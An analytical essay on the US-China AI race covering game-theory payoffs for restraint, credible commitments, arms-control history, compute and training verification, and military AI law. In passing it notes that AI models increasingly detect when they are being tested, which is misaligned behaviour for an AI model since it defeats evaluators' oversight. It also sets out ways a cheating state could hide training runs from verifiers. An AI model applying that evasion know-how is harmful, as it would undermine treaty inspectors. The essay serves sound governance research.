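Repeating the game can sustain cooperation. Suppose each state restrains itself until it catches the other racing, and then races forever. A state that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. With these payoffs, a state gains nothing by cheating if it values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But the other state has to detect the cheating, and there has to be a next round. A state that expects the first superintelligence to decide the rivalry permanently will treat the game as having only one round.

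A state's incentive to race depends on how much it would gain from coming second. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries, exactly one of which develops AGI. Each country's payoff depends on whether it develops AGI first or adopts it later, and a country can accelerate by spending less on reducing risk. The main result is that countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of accelerating. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

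If AI spreads so quickly that the loser can have most of the winner's technology within months, coming first is worth less and states have less reason to gamble on it. The exception is a self-reinforcing lead, in which the leader's AI builds the next model faster than anyone can copy the last one.

### What a chance of disaster changes

Now suppose that racing carries a chance *p* of a disaster that inflicts a loss of *L* on each state, whoever causes it. Assume for now that *p* is the same whether one state races or two.

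| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −pL, 4 − pL |
| **A races** | 4 − pL, −pL | 1 − pL, 1 − pL |

If its rival restrains, a state can expect a payoff of 4 − *pL* from racing and 3 from restraining, where *p* is the chance of disaster and *L* is the resulting loss. Racing alone is therefore worse than restraining once *pL* exceeds 1. If *L* is 20, five times the payoff from racing alone without a disaster, this happens when *p* exceeds 5%. At a 10% chance of disaster, the expected payoff from racing alone is only 2.

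But if its rival races, a state gets 1 − pL by racing too and −pL by holding back. The danger is the same either way, so racing is worth 1 more no matter how large the danger is.

Babic and Wong (2026) think AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but anyone can catch a rabbit alone. There are two stable outcomes: everyone hunts the stag, or everyone hunts rabbits. The first is better for all of them, but a hunter who waits for the stag while the others chase rabbits goes hungry. For Washington and Beijing, part of the benefit of cooperating is preventing mistakes, such as escalating because each overestimates the threat from the other.

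A second state that joins the race may add risk of its own. If it raises the chance of disaster by more than 1/*L*, where *L* is the loss from disaster as a multiple of the gain from racing, restraint is its better choice even if its rival races. Suppose each racer has an independent 10% chance of causing the disaster. The chance with two racers is 19%, so the second adds 9 percentage points. At *L* = 20, its expected loss from that added risk is 1.8, which exceeds its gain of 1 from racing. But the risks may not be independent. If only the first system to arrive is dangerous, a second racer adds danger mainly by making both sides hurry.

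### How much confidence a state needs

When a second racer adds no risk, a state's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to restrain. Call that probability *t*. With these payoffs, restraint is the better bet when *t* × *p* × *L* is more than 1:

| Chance of disaster from racing | Confidence needed if L = 20 | Confidence needed if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Racing pays anyway | 100% |
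| 5% | 100% | 20% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 25% | 5% |

The disagreement is therefore about *p*, *L* and trust. Someone who thinks a disaster is likely and terrible needs only slight confidence in the other side to favor restraint, while someone who thinks it remote will want to race even if they trust the other side completely. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. That confidence need not come from goodwill. Wagman proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would depend on having a way to check compliance.

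The value of *p* should be the risk that racing adds, but people often enter the total risk from AI instead. The survey of AI researchers that MIRI cites, for example, concerned total risk. If racing carries a 10% risk and careful joint development would still carry 8%, *p* is 2%. At *L* = 20, that is too low for restraint to be in a state's interest.

Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that states will race even if catastrophe is likely, because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only the winner gets the prize. This is partly right, but sharing a disaster does not reduce a state's own loss, which is still *L*. The paper's better argument is that states see defeat and the loss of sovereignty as the worse outcome. Suppose a state that is left behind gets −10 instead of 0. At *p* = 10% and *L* = 20, it must then be about 92% confident that its rival will restrain before it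 does so itself, up from 50%. Fear of domination makes restraint harder because misplaced trust does more harm, but a state that is sure of its rival's restraint still has no reason to cheat.

The cost of losing control, *L*, is also tied to the size of the prize. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* points out that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, losing control of it would be catastrophic. An advocate of racing therefore cannot easily assume both a huge prize and a small *L*. *The Selfish Moratorium* likewise finds a hidden assumption about this cost in the objection that any state would defect from a pause. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* contrasts AI with nuclear arms races, which it accepts as true prisoner's dilemmas. The contrast is reasonable for superintelligence but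 weaker for a targeting system or a hacking tool, which can do great damage without threatening its owner's survival.

### What the advocates of mutual restraint assume

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI development is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Mutual restraint would not be stable under the payoffs in the first table. Their conclusion holds in a single round only if two conditions are met. First, each country must value joint restraint above racing alone, which means that *p* times *L* exceeds 1 or that a penalty has the same effect. Second, each must believe that the other will comply. Their second essay, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), addresses the second condition by arguing that constraints on development and deployment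 can be open to verification, reporting and independent audit.

If the disaster is too unlikely or too mild to make restraint worthwhile, each government will sign the agreement and then look for a way to cheat, so the agreement will need penalties as well as inspectors. If restraint is in both governments' interest but the audits don't work, they may race even though both want restraint.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue, without assigning payoffs, that a country that races could lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI. The first two dangers reduce what a racer can expect to win, so the 4 in the table is too high. The third is *p* times *L*. They assume that *L* could be as large as human extinction and that *p* is uncertain but too high to ignore.

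Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing. They see no secrecy or technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race, and no Chinese public statements or behaviour that clearly suggest an attempt to reach superintelligence first. They fear that American talk of a race could start one. In the stag hunt, that would leave both countries worse off, because each would give up the mutual restraint it preferred. But public behaviour is weak evidence about a programme that a government would want to hide, and China has since proposed its own export controls on AI technology. If Rendall and colleagues are wrong about China, restraint would leave the United States with the payoff of 0 in the table.

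In 2024 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the danger of losing control of AI was a reason to race, because a healthy American lead would leave time to use part of it for safety work and to negotiate from strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this argument assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would actually use its lead for safety. They also fear that an American monopoly could empower a dictator in the United States. The assumption about Washington is the easier one to test, since a government that meant to use its lead for safety could say in advance what would make it slow down.

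Rendall and colleagues want countries to share solutions to the alignment problem, because no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI. They compare this to the United States helping the Soviet Union during the Cold War with locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If both sides are already racing, sharing clearly helps. With *L* at 20, cutting *p* from 10% to 4% raises each side's payoff from −1 to 0.2. But if both sides are holding back because racing is dangerous, the same improvement could restart the race, because it raises a lone racer's payoff from 2 to 3.2, above the 3 it gets from joint restraint. Partial progress on safety should therefore come with limits on how fast anyone may exploit it, but this risk does not justify keeping safety research secret.

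#### Countries that are not in equal positions

The tables treat the two countries as identical, but the United States is ahead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Suppose joint restraint is worth only 2 to China, not 3. China would then prefer to race alone unless *p* times *L* exceeded 2, so at *L* = 20 the threshold for *p* would rise from 5% to 10%. Salib argues that the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. If China believed the threat, and throttling would reduce a lone racer's payoff by 1, the threshold would return to 5%.

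China Books Review's *Before parity* concludes from nuclear history that there will be no credible conversation about control until Beijing has comparable capabilities. Equality would make joint restraint worth about the same to both countries, but both would run the risks of racing while China closed the gap. In the meantime, *Before parity* suggests a more limited reciprocal pause whenever a new model crosses a defined threshold, to give defenders time to catch up.

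An American who thinks China is weaker than it looks may worry less about China racing while the United States holds back. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who think pacing American development would let China win have misread China's capabilities. The title refers to a Soviet lead in missiles that many Americans feared around 1960 but that did not exist. If the side that holds back can expect a payoff above 1, rather than 0, restraint is its better choice even when the rival races.

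Chinese developers might slow down if American models stopped improving, since they have much less computing power and have learned partly from those models. This is more plausible for a short American pause. Expecting it during a long one seems too optimistic, because Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. Nobody has seen how well Chinese developers would do in the lead.

### Promising not to exploit a lead

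Even a country that intends to win the AI race could reduce the danger by making its rivals less afraid of losing. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They mean restraint in using AI, which is compatible with building it.

The concern is preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be too weak later. A rival might fear that AI will give the United States a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. Scholars disagree sharply about how likely such an attack is. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over seemingly harmless activity by another nuclear power, but easier to imagine if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself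 very quickly.

An imperfect promise can still help. The rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. Suppose, for illustration, that Beijing puts these chances at 50%, 50% and 40%. It then sees a 10% chance of losing its independence. If that would be a loss of 100, and a war that removed the danger would be a loss of 8, Beijing has a reason to attack, because its expected loss without a war is 10. An American promise that halved the last probability to 20% would cut the expected loss to 5, and an attack would no longer be worthwhile. The promise might not need to be permanent if the rival expected to catch up.

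Patell and Guest describe two ways to make such a promise credible. **Costly signals** are actions that would hurt a government if it had bad intentions. For example, a government can "tie its hands" by publicly promising to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation. **Foreclosure guarantees** go further by making the feared action very difficult or impossible. The possible measures they list range from writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications that guide a model's behaviour to using hardware that keeps AI systems from having certain capabilities.

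They see two main obstacles. The first is that AI could change the balance of power so much that whatever a government gives up today would look trivial. A government that secretly meant to dominate others might willingly make a promise that required large sacrifices, wait until it had the advantage, and then break it. Its voters might not punish it for that, and other countries, which punish broken promises mostly in later dealings, might by then have little influence. The second obstacle is that intentions can change, either because an election replaces the leaders who made the promise or because power changes those who stay in office.

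Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is difficult if everyone is certain that only the United States will get powerful AI, but more feasible under realistic uncertainty. That is a fair reading of the theory, but the present US government is poorly placed to make credible promises of restraint. It has said it wants global AI dominance, and in its dispute with Anthropic it refused to let a supplier rule out even particular military uses. Rivals therefore have little reason to expect it to accept stricter limits for the benefit of foreigners.

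Guarantees are therefore more promising than declarations, but they are the least developed part of the plan. The United States would have to show a rival enough about its systems to prove that it could not misuse them, without revealing how to attack them. If it managed that, it would help prevent war and also make a slowdown easier to agree on, because a country that expected to survive coming second would need less confidence in its rival.

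### What major powers have given up

States have faced similar choices over other weapons. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, could find no clear case of major powers holding back from developing a powerful weapon or other military technology without a substitute ready. A substitute may matter because it would keep a state from falling to 0 in the payoff table when its rival cheats.

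Nuclear weapons fit the claim best. None of the five states that the non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers has disarmed. South Africa dismantled its small arsenal around 1990, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on their territory, but none of these four was a major power. The United States and Russia scrapped most of their warheads after the Cold War but kept enough to destroy each other.

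Having a substitute for a weapon did not guarantee restraint either. In 1949 scientific advisers to the American government opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, arguing that the United States could answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb with its existing atomic bombs. President Truman went ahead a few months later.

The nearest thing to a nuclear counterexample is the 1972 treaty on missile defence. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit defences against ballistic missiles and not to develop certain kinds, such as space-based systems. Both could rely on the threat of retaliation instead, which counts as a substitute if the term includes any other means of security. The technology also worked badly at the time. The United States withdrew in 2002, when it wanted broader defences.

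Biological weapons are a harder test, because American trials in the 1960s suggested that germs sprayed from aircraft could reach targets across a huge area. President Nixon nevertheless renounced them in 1969, and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned them. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and germs were difficult to control once released. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its own programme. The cheating was extremely dangerous, but it did not leave the United States defenceless, which is roughly what the theory of substitutes would predict.

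Chemical weapons also support the claim. The major powers used gas heavily in the First World War, banned its use in 1925, and agreed in the 1990s to destroy their stocks under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia declared that it had finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, though Britain blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018. Soldiers can protect themselves from gas with masks and suits, and explosives can achieve most of the same military effects. However, international inspectors watched Russia and the United States destroy their declared stocks, which weakens a related point in Emery-Xu and colleagues, that great powers have not accepted monitoring as invasive as nuclear inspections.

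States lost the least by giving up **blinding lasers**. In 1995, they banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them widely. Soldiers could still shoot their enemies, and armies kept lasers for measuring distances, guiding weapons and dazzling opponents temporarily.

The claim fits these four cases, but partly because it is so flexible. Almost every weapon has some substitute, and it is easy to decide afterwards that a weapon the great powers abandoned was never very powerful. Battleships, for example, were the strongest weapons at sea when the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited them in the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. But the signatories kept some battleships, and put money into cruisers and aircraft carriers. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht uses the treaty to argue against the idea of settling international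 rules before powerful AI exists, since the naval powers agreed only after they had begun to race.

The comparison is also incomplete, because a battleship does not threaten the navy that owns it. Biological and chemical weapons endanger their own users more than any others on this list, and major powers agreed to ban both. If AI developers can show that a certain kind of system would be dangerous to its owner, the record offers more hope for restraint than Emery-Xu and colleagues' rule suggests. However, the states that gave up biological and chemical weapons also had substitutes for them, so it is unclear from these few cases which reason led them to do so.

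Advanced AI as a whole has no ready substitute, so the historical record gives little reason to expect the United States or China to forgo it. Narrower limits look much more feasible because they leave states with alternatives. A state could agree not to let AI improve itself at full speed and still use its existing models, or renounce AI-designed pathogens and keep its other weapons.

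## Whether restraint can be verified

A narrow limit is easier for a state to accept, but the state still needs to know whether its rival is keeping to it. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and as Daley recalls, their disagreement came down to how many inspections each would allow on its territory every year. Moscow offered two or three, and Washington wanted at least seven. That summer they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and kept testing underground.

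Governments negotiating over AI may end up with a similar compromise, because some limits are much easier to check than others:

| What an agreement limits | What an inspector could observe | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | Sales and customs records; serial numbers in declared data centres | Smuggled chips; chips sold before counting began |
| Large training runs | Buildings, grid connections, heat, patterns of power use | Runs that use few chips at each site |
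| Automated AI research | Code, logs and model activity at known companies | Small experiments; models working on secret chips |
| Release of weights | Any public release, almost at once | Private transfers and theft |
| Military use | Hardware, exercises, wreckage | What the software decides, and any later change to it |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) borrows a distinction from the IAEA, which checks that a state's declaration is both correct and complete. For AI, a declaration is correct if the declared chips are doing what their owner claims, and complete if it leaves out no chips that matter. Most of the new tools help verify correctness, but completeness is harder to verify.

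### Why large training runs are visible

Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times a level that about 30 models had passed by 2025. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so assume that each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of an H100's peak speed. The run then needs:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

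To finish in 90 days, the developer needs about 32,000 chips. If each uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site draws about 45 megawatts continuously. That takes a large grid connection and a lot of cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. Infrared imaging can also find undeclared data centres by their heat, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

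A patient developer could make the same model much less conspicuously. The figures below assume that the computing power needed for a given level of ability keeps falling threefold a year:

| How the developer trains the model | Chips at each site | Power at each site |
|---|---|---|
| One site, 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| One site, 360 days | 8,000 | 11 MW |
| One site, 90 days, using algorithms from two years later | 3,600 | 5 MW |
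| One site, 360 days, using those later algorithms | 900 | 1.3 MW |
| Ten sites, 360 days, using those later algorithms | 90 | 0.13 MW |

An unmonitored site with 90 chips would violate MIRI's draft agreement, which requires any cluster above 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Enforcing that rule would require finding the site, which would use no more power than many ordinary commercial buildings.

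Hiding in this way slows training and creates network traffic, because the scattered sites have to keep exchanging updates. The developer also has to wait two years for the better algorithms and another year for the run, and ends up with a model that was impressive three years earlier. That model would be useless in an open race, but it could be what a cheat wanted under a halt that froze everyone else at today's level.

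### Counting chips and finding them

A chip registry would record the owner and address of every advanced chip and update the record at each sale. Sellers and customs offices already hold some of this information, but no international registry tracks chips from owner to owner. A registry would miss chips that disappeared before it began, including those already smuggled into China.

Location checks based on signal delays, which Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, could show when a registered chip has moved. A server in a known place sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer correctly, and times the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within a millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away but cannot make it seem closer. The check works only if the chip is connected and holds a secret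 key that its owner cannot copy.

Inspectors could count chips and examine cables in a data centre today, if the host let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but that physical access can often substitute for them.

Relying on access alone could make an agreement very expensive. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims any expertise, argues in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty pausing training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, with inspectors and satellites confirming that they stayed off. Better verification tools would let the data centres switch back on, which could make governments more willing to sign because each would give up less.

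### Telling what the chips are doing

The same chips can train a model or run a finished one for customers (inference). During training, thousands of chips repeatedly process data and then share their results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that tracks this cycle even as it drifts. On simulated data, with power measured at least twice a second, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator had declared as inference, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

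The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the training. The only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each step wildly. At best it hid training in 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, this method also required 93% to 267% more computing power to produce an equally good model. A cheat would therefore need roughly two to four times as many chips, which would be harder to hide. If the 0.1% applies to each day's check, an agency watching 1,000 honest sites would have to investigate about one false alarm a day.

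These are good results, but a real data centre is messier than a simulation. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from a real Nvidia H200, and its method can reveal training hidden among customers' requests. But the method compares the chip's electric current with a reference recording, so an operator who corrupts the recording can defeat it. Inspectors who authenticate a nuclear warhead by comparing it with a reference warhead have the same problem.

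Other researchers want to check the data going in and out of AI clusters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's traffic where the data centre connects to the outside world, which would give inspectors raw evidence to compare with the operator's account. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. The company suggests such proofs could help check limits on the pace of AI development. But the proofs cover only the answers they accompany, so inspectors would also need to know that the chips were doing nothing else.

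Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying entirely on methods that confirm chips are only running permitted models. These methods could support a complete pause on training. A measured approach would allow some training so that development can continue in stages, so it needs a way to check that training stays within agreed limits, which is harder.

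Most of these methods are still being researched. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how to produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to weights or infrastructure, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). A tool also has to be acceptable to both sides, and China would have good reason to suspect that an American meter was being used to spy. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore discusses how to develop tools that both countries trust.

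### Records, audits and tests

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. Staff and AI classifiers would separate work that makes models more capable from all other work. Each company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had classified as other work. An outside auditor would check the results. In the paper's example, a company uses 66% of its computing power to improve capabilities when it is unrestrained and 20% when it is slowing down.

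Dean and Larsen admit that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating. A company could use outside computers that its log does not cover, or label capability research as something else. They argue that tougher auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That would be more than enough to distinguish 66% from 20%, but it would not rule out a single forbidden training run. If the error is a share of all computing power, a company with a million H100-equivalents would have an error of 60,000 chips, almost twice as many as the 90-day run needs.

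*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost every limit on AI research short of switching the chips off depends on such disclosures. Even a rule that delayed a company's internal use of a new model would need them, because the company could otherwise run the model early on unmonitored chips.

Martin and Kelly base their governance model on constraints that outsiders can audit. A good test of any proposed limit is whether an auditor could check it. "Use no more than 20% of your computing power on capability research" passes, because an auditor can compare the number with the logs. No audit today can establish whether a model could escape human control, so a ban on building such a model fails the test. The governance model's weakness is incomplete coverage, since auditors can do a lot with a company that opens its records to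 them but much less about a government project that appears in no one's records.

Companies and governments already test models, and could use the results to check compliance with an agreement. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of developers, which would at least clarify how much confidence each audit deserves.

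### Which research inspectors could detect

Some proposals, including MIRI's draft, also restrict research into better methods. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (June 2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI asks how governments could check compliance with such a restriction, but leaves open which research it should cover. He considers three kinds of violator: a government with secret data centres, a well-known company that mostly obeys the law, and academics or small groups who continue the restricted research.

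Inspectors could not reliably find small experiments. About half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ operations. Eight chips would finish that many operations in under four days at the speed assumed earlier. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster that small.

Larger experiments are easier to detect, and researchers often need them because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one. Inspectors could review the code for every training run on monitored chips and look for unfamiliar methods. Someone could still discover a method using eight hidden chips, but would then struggle to use it in the world's largest data centres.

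The people who can advance frontier AI probably number in the tens of thousands, few enough to monitor. But if AI takes over most of their work, a secret project will need only chips and a capable model. Monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal objections than monitoring people, but governments could do it only on chips they know about.

Scher lists 28 verification mechanisms, some much closer to ready than others. For known companies, the most promising is software that reads code and model activity and alerts human inspectors only to likely violations. It would still be hard to prove that the software had checked everything and that nobody had tricked it. Auditors could also work inside AI companies full time, as government inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. A cheaper option is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements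 that no forbidden research is going on, but this would not stop a skilled violator.

Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the best ways to find secret projects, and both are available now. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could add asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors could also interview AI researchers, as inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can interview staff at chemical sites. The convention also allows inspections of any site at short notice, but its inspectors have never carried one out.

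Whistleblowing works best against large projects. If each person who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that somebody reveals it within a year is 92% for a project with 500 people but only 22% for one with 50. Automation will therefore weaken one of the best tools against secret projects by reducing the number of people they need.

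Where detection fails, Scher proposes prevention. Governments would try to stop anyone from building a model that could automate AI research. If such a model already existed, they would protect its weights and restrict chips to running approved models. They would also keep today's best methods and data secret, so that a hidden project would start further behind.

These measures would give states more time but not certainty. The paper compares restricting chips to the copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record. It also includes a guess that making the research illegal would cut the total effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. Even if that is right, the remaining research could include the secret state project that other governments feared most. Several of the tools could also help a government spy on its citizens or suppress legitimate research, so any international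 AI agency would need strict limits on its powers.

### Why military AI is harder to check

In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how this will work.

Software can change after the inspector leaves. Suppose a drone's software lets it attack only after its operator presses a button. An army could remove that step from a whole fleet with one update, and the drones would look the same. An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and check later whether it still matches. But armies at war update their software constantly, so inspectors would have to approve every update or accept that the fingerprints would soon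 stop matching.

Inspection can also reveal military secrets whose exposure could get people killed. To judge whether a targeting program waits for a person's approval, an inspector may need to see how it recognises targets. An enemy who learned that could disguise its vehicles or fool the sensors. A company can protect its trade secrets by letting software do most of an audit, but for an army, even a short list of findings might reveal something an enemy could use.

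Even with full access, inspectors could not tell whether human control meant anything. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target were still formally making the decision. An army could keep sealed logs of what its software recommended and how long a person took to approve each recommendation. The logs would help investigators if the army agreed to hand them over after a disputed strike, but they would not reassure a rival before a war.

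### What a ban achieved without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no system for checking that its members comply. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

The Biological Weapons Convention still achieved something. The United States had destroyed its stockpile by the time the treaty came into force in 1975. More than 180 states have joined, and no government now openly claims to have biological weapons. A state that wants them has to hide them, which makes it harder to train troops to use them or threaten anyone with them.

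Nobody could use the Biological Weapons Convention to expose the secret Soviet programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the real cause, but the convention gave them no right to inspect the site. President Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

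The Soviet programme also shows how long a closed state can keep a secret. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet about 15 years passed before a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and revealed its scale. That is one decisive informant in hundreds of thousands of person-years, a rate far below the 0.5% a year assumed above. Rewards and asylum might encourage more people to inform, but a secret AI project could have a much smaller staff.

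Governments began negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and company secrets. Both objections also apply to inspecting AI, and they are hard to resolve together because inspections that protect secrets better usually reveal less about cheating.

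An unverified ban is most useful for things that few states badly want, such as pathogens designed with AI. It gives most governments a reason not to develop them, and everyone else grounds to object if any government does. It would be a poor way to stop self-improving AI, because the possible gain is much larger and one hidden programme could defeat the ban's purpose.

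## Existing rules and forums for military AI

Most of what governments have agreed about military AI is not binding, unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, which binds its members although nobody inspects them. The exceptions are the law of armed conflict and a duty to review new weapons. Both are older than modern AI and apply to it because they apply to every weapon.

| Mechanism | Who belongs | Does it bind? | Development or use? | Who checks? |
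|---|---|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) | Every party to an armed conflict | Yes | Use | Courts and investigators, afterwards |
| Weapon reviews under Article 36 | More than 170 states, but not the United States, India or Israel | Yes | Development and purchase | Each state checks itself |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | 128 states, including the United States, Russia and China | Not yet, and perhaps never | Undecided | Nobody |
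| General Assembly resolutions | All 193 UN members can vote | No | Both | Nobody |
| 2026 summit text on responsible military AI | 45 states, but not the United States, China or Russia | No | Both | Nobody |
| Political Declaration of 2023 | 58 states by late 2024, led by the United States | No | Both | Nobody |
| US-China statement of 2024 | Two states | No | Use of nuclear weapons | Nobody |

Among the existing rules and forums for military AI, only Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions both binds states and applies before anyone uses a weapon. It leaves the state that wants the weapon to judge whether the weapon is lawful.

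### What the law of armed conflict already requires

Three rules of international humanitarian law matter most for AI, and they apply whether a person, a sensor or a neural network picked the target. Attackers must distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians. They must not attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must also take feasible precautions, such as checking the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

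These rules govern attacks, so a laboratory does not break them by training a targeting model. Enforcement also comes late, if at all. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, attacking civilians is a crime only if it is intentional. An officer who launches a poorly tested drone, hoping it will work, probably does not intend to attack civilians. The officer's state would still be responsible for an unlawful attack, but the victims often have no court that can make the state compensate them.

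Governments disagree about whether this law is enough. According to the legal news service Jurist, Russia contends that it already covers autonomous weapons, while most governments at the UN talks in November 2026 said it was not designed for automated targeting. Russia is right that the law applies, but applying it raises questions that no treaty covers. For example, a commander deciding to attack has to weigh the expected harm to civilians, but no treaty limits how old that judgement can be when the weapon selects its target. If a drone takes off at noon and picks its target at four, a market may have opened next to the target since the commander made the judgement.

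### How a weapon review works, and where learning breaks it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, "means or method of warfare" to determine whether using it would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The United States never ratified the protocol, but its armed forces have reviewed new weapons as a matter of policy since the 1970s.

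Imagine a drone that patrols an area and attacks tanks, which it recognises by their shape. A review would go roughly like this:

1. Reviewers decide whether the item is a weapon, or a means or method of warfare. The drone clearly is.
2. They check whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon outright, as one does for blinding lasers.
3. They check the general bans on weapons that cause needless suffering and on weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target.
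4. They ask whether the army could use the drone lawfully in the way it intends. With a rifle, the answer depends mostly on the soldier. The drone does part of the soldier's job, so reviewers need to know how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank, and in what weather and terrain.
5. They reject the drone, approve it or attach conditions. They might allow it only over open desert, for at most 30 minutes, and with the version of the software they tested.

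A system that learns is hardest to review at the fourth step. Suppose reviewers want 95% confidence that the drone would attack the wrong object less than once in 1,000 encounters. If it makes no mistakes in testing, they need about 3,000 test encounters, the point at which 0.999ⁿ falls below 0.05, where *n* is the number of encounters. If it makes one mistake, they need about 4,700.

An army could manage such a test once, but the result would apply only to the version tested. An army that retrained the model every two weeks would need about 78,000 flawless encounters a year. It would have to simulate nearly all of them, so the result would be only as reliable as the simulation. A weapon that keeps learning in the field is even harder to test, because the version in use is never the one that was tested.

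The best remedy is to freeze the model before fielding it and to repeat the review whenever retraining could change what it attacks. A 2023 Pentagon directive came close to this by requiring new tests after changes to an autonomous weapon, including changes caused by machine learning. Even if the model is frozen, the enemy will start disguising its tanks once the drone appears, and the test conditions will no longer match those on the battlefield.

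Reviewers also have no legal standard for an acceptable error rate. One in 1,000 is only an example, and a state could choose one in 50 without breaking any explicit rule. The state could compare the drone with human gunners, but armies rarely publish how often their gunners hit the wrong target.

A government can argue that software that suggests targets is not a weapon, because it fires nothing, and so needs no legal review. Some lawyers would call it a means or method of warfare, which would require review, but Article 36 leaves the decision to the government concerned. A system like Lavender, which Israel reportedly used in Gaza, could therefore enter service without any legal review.

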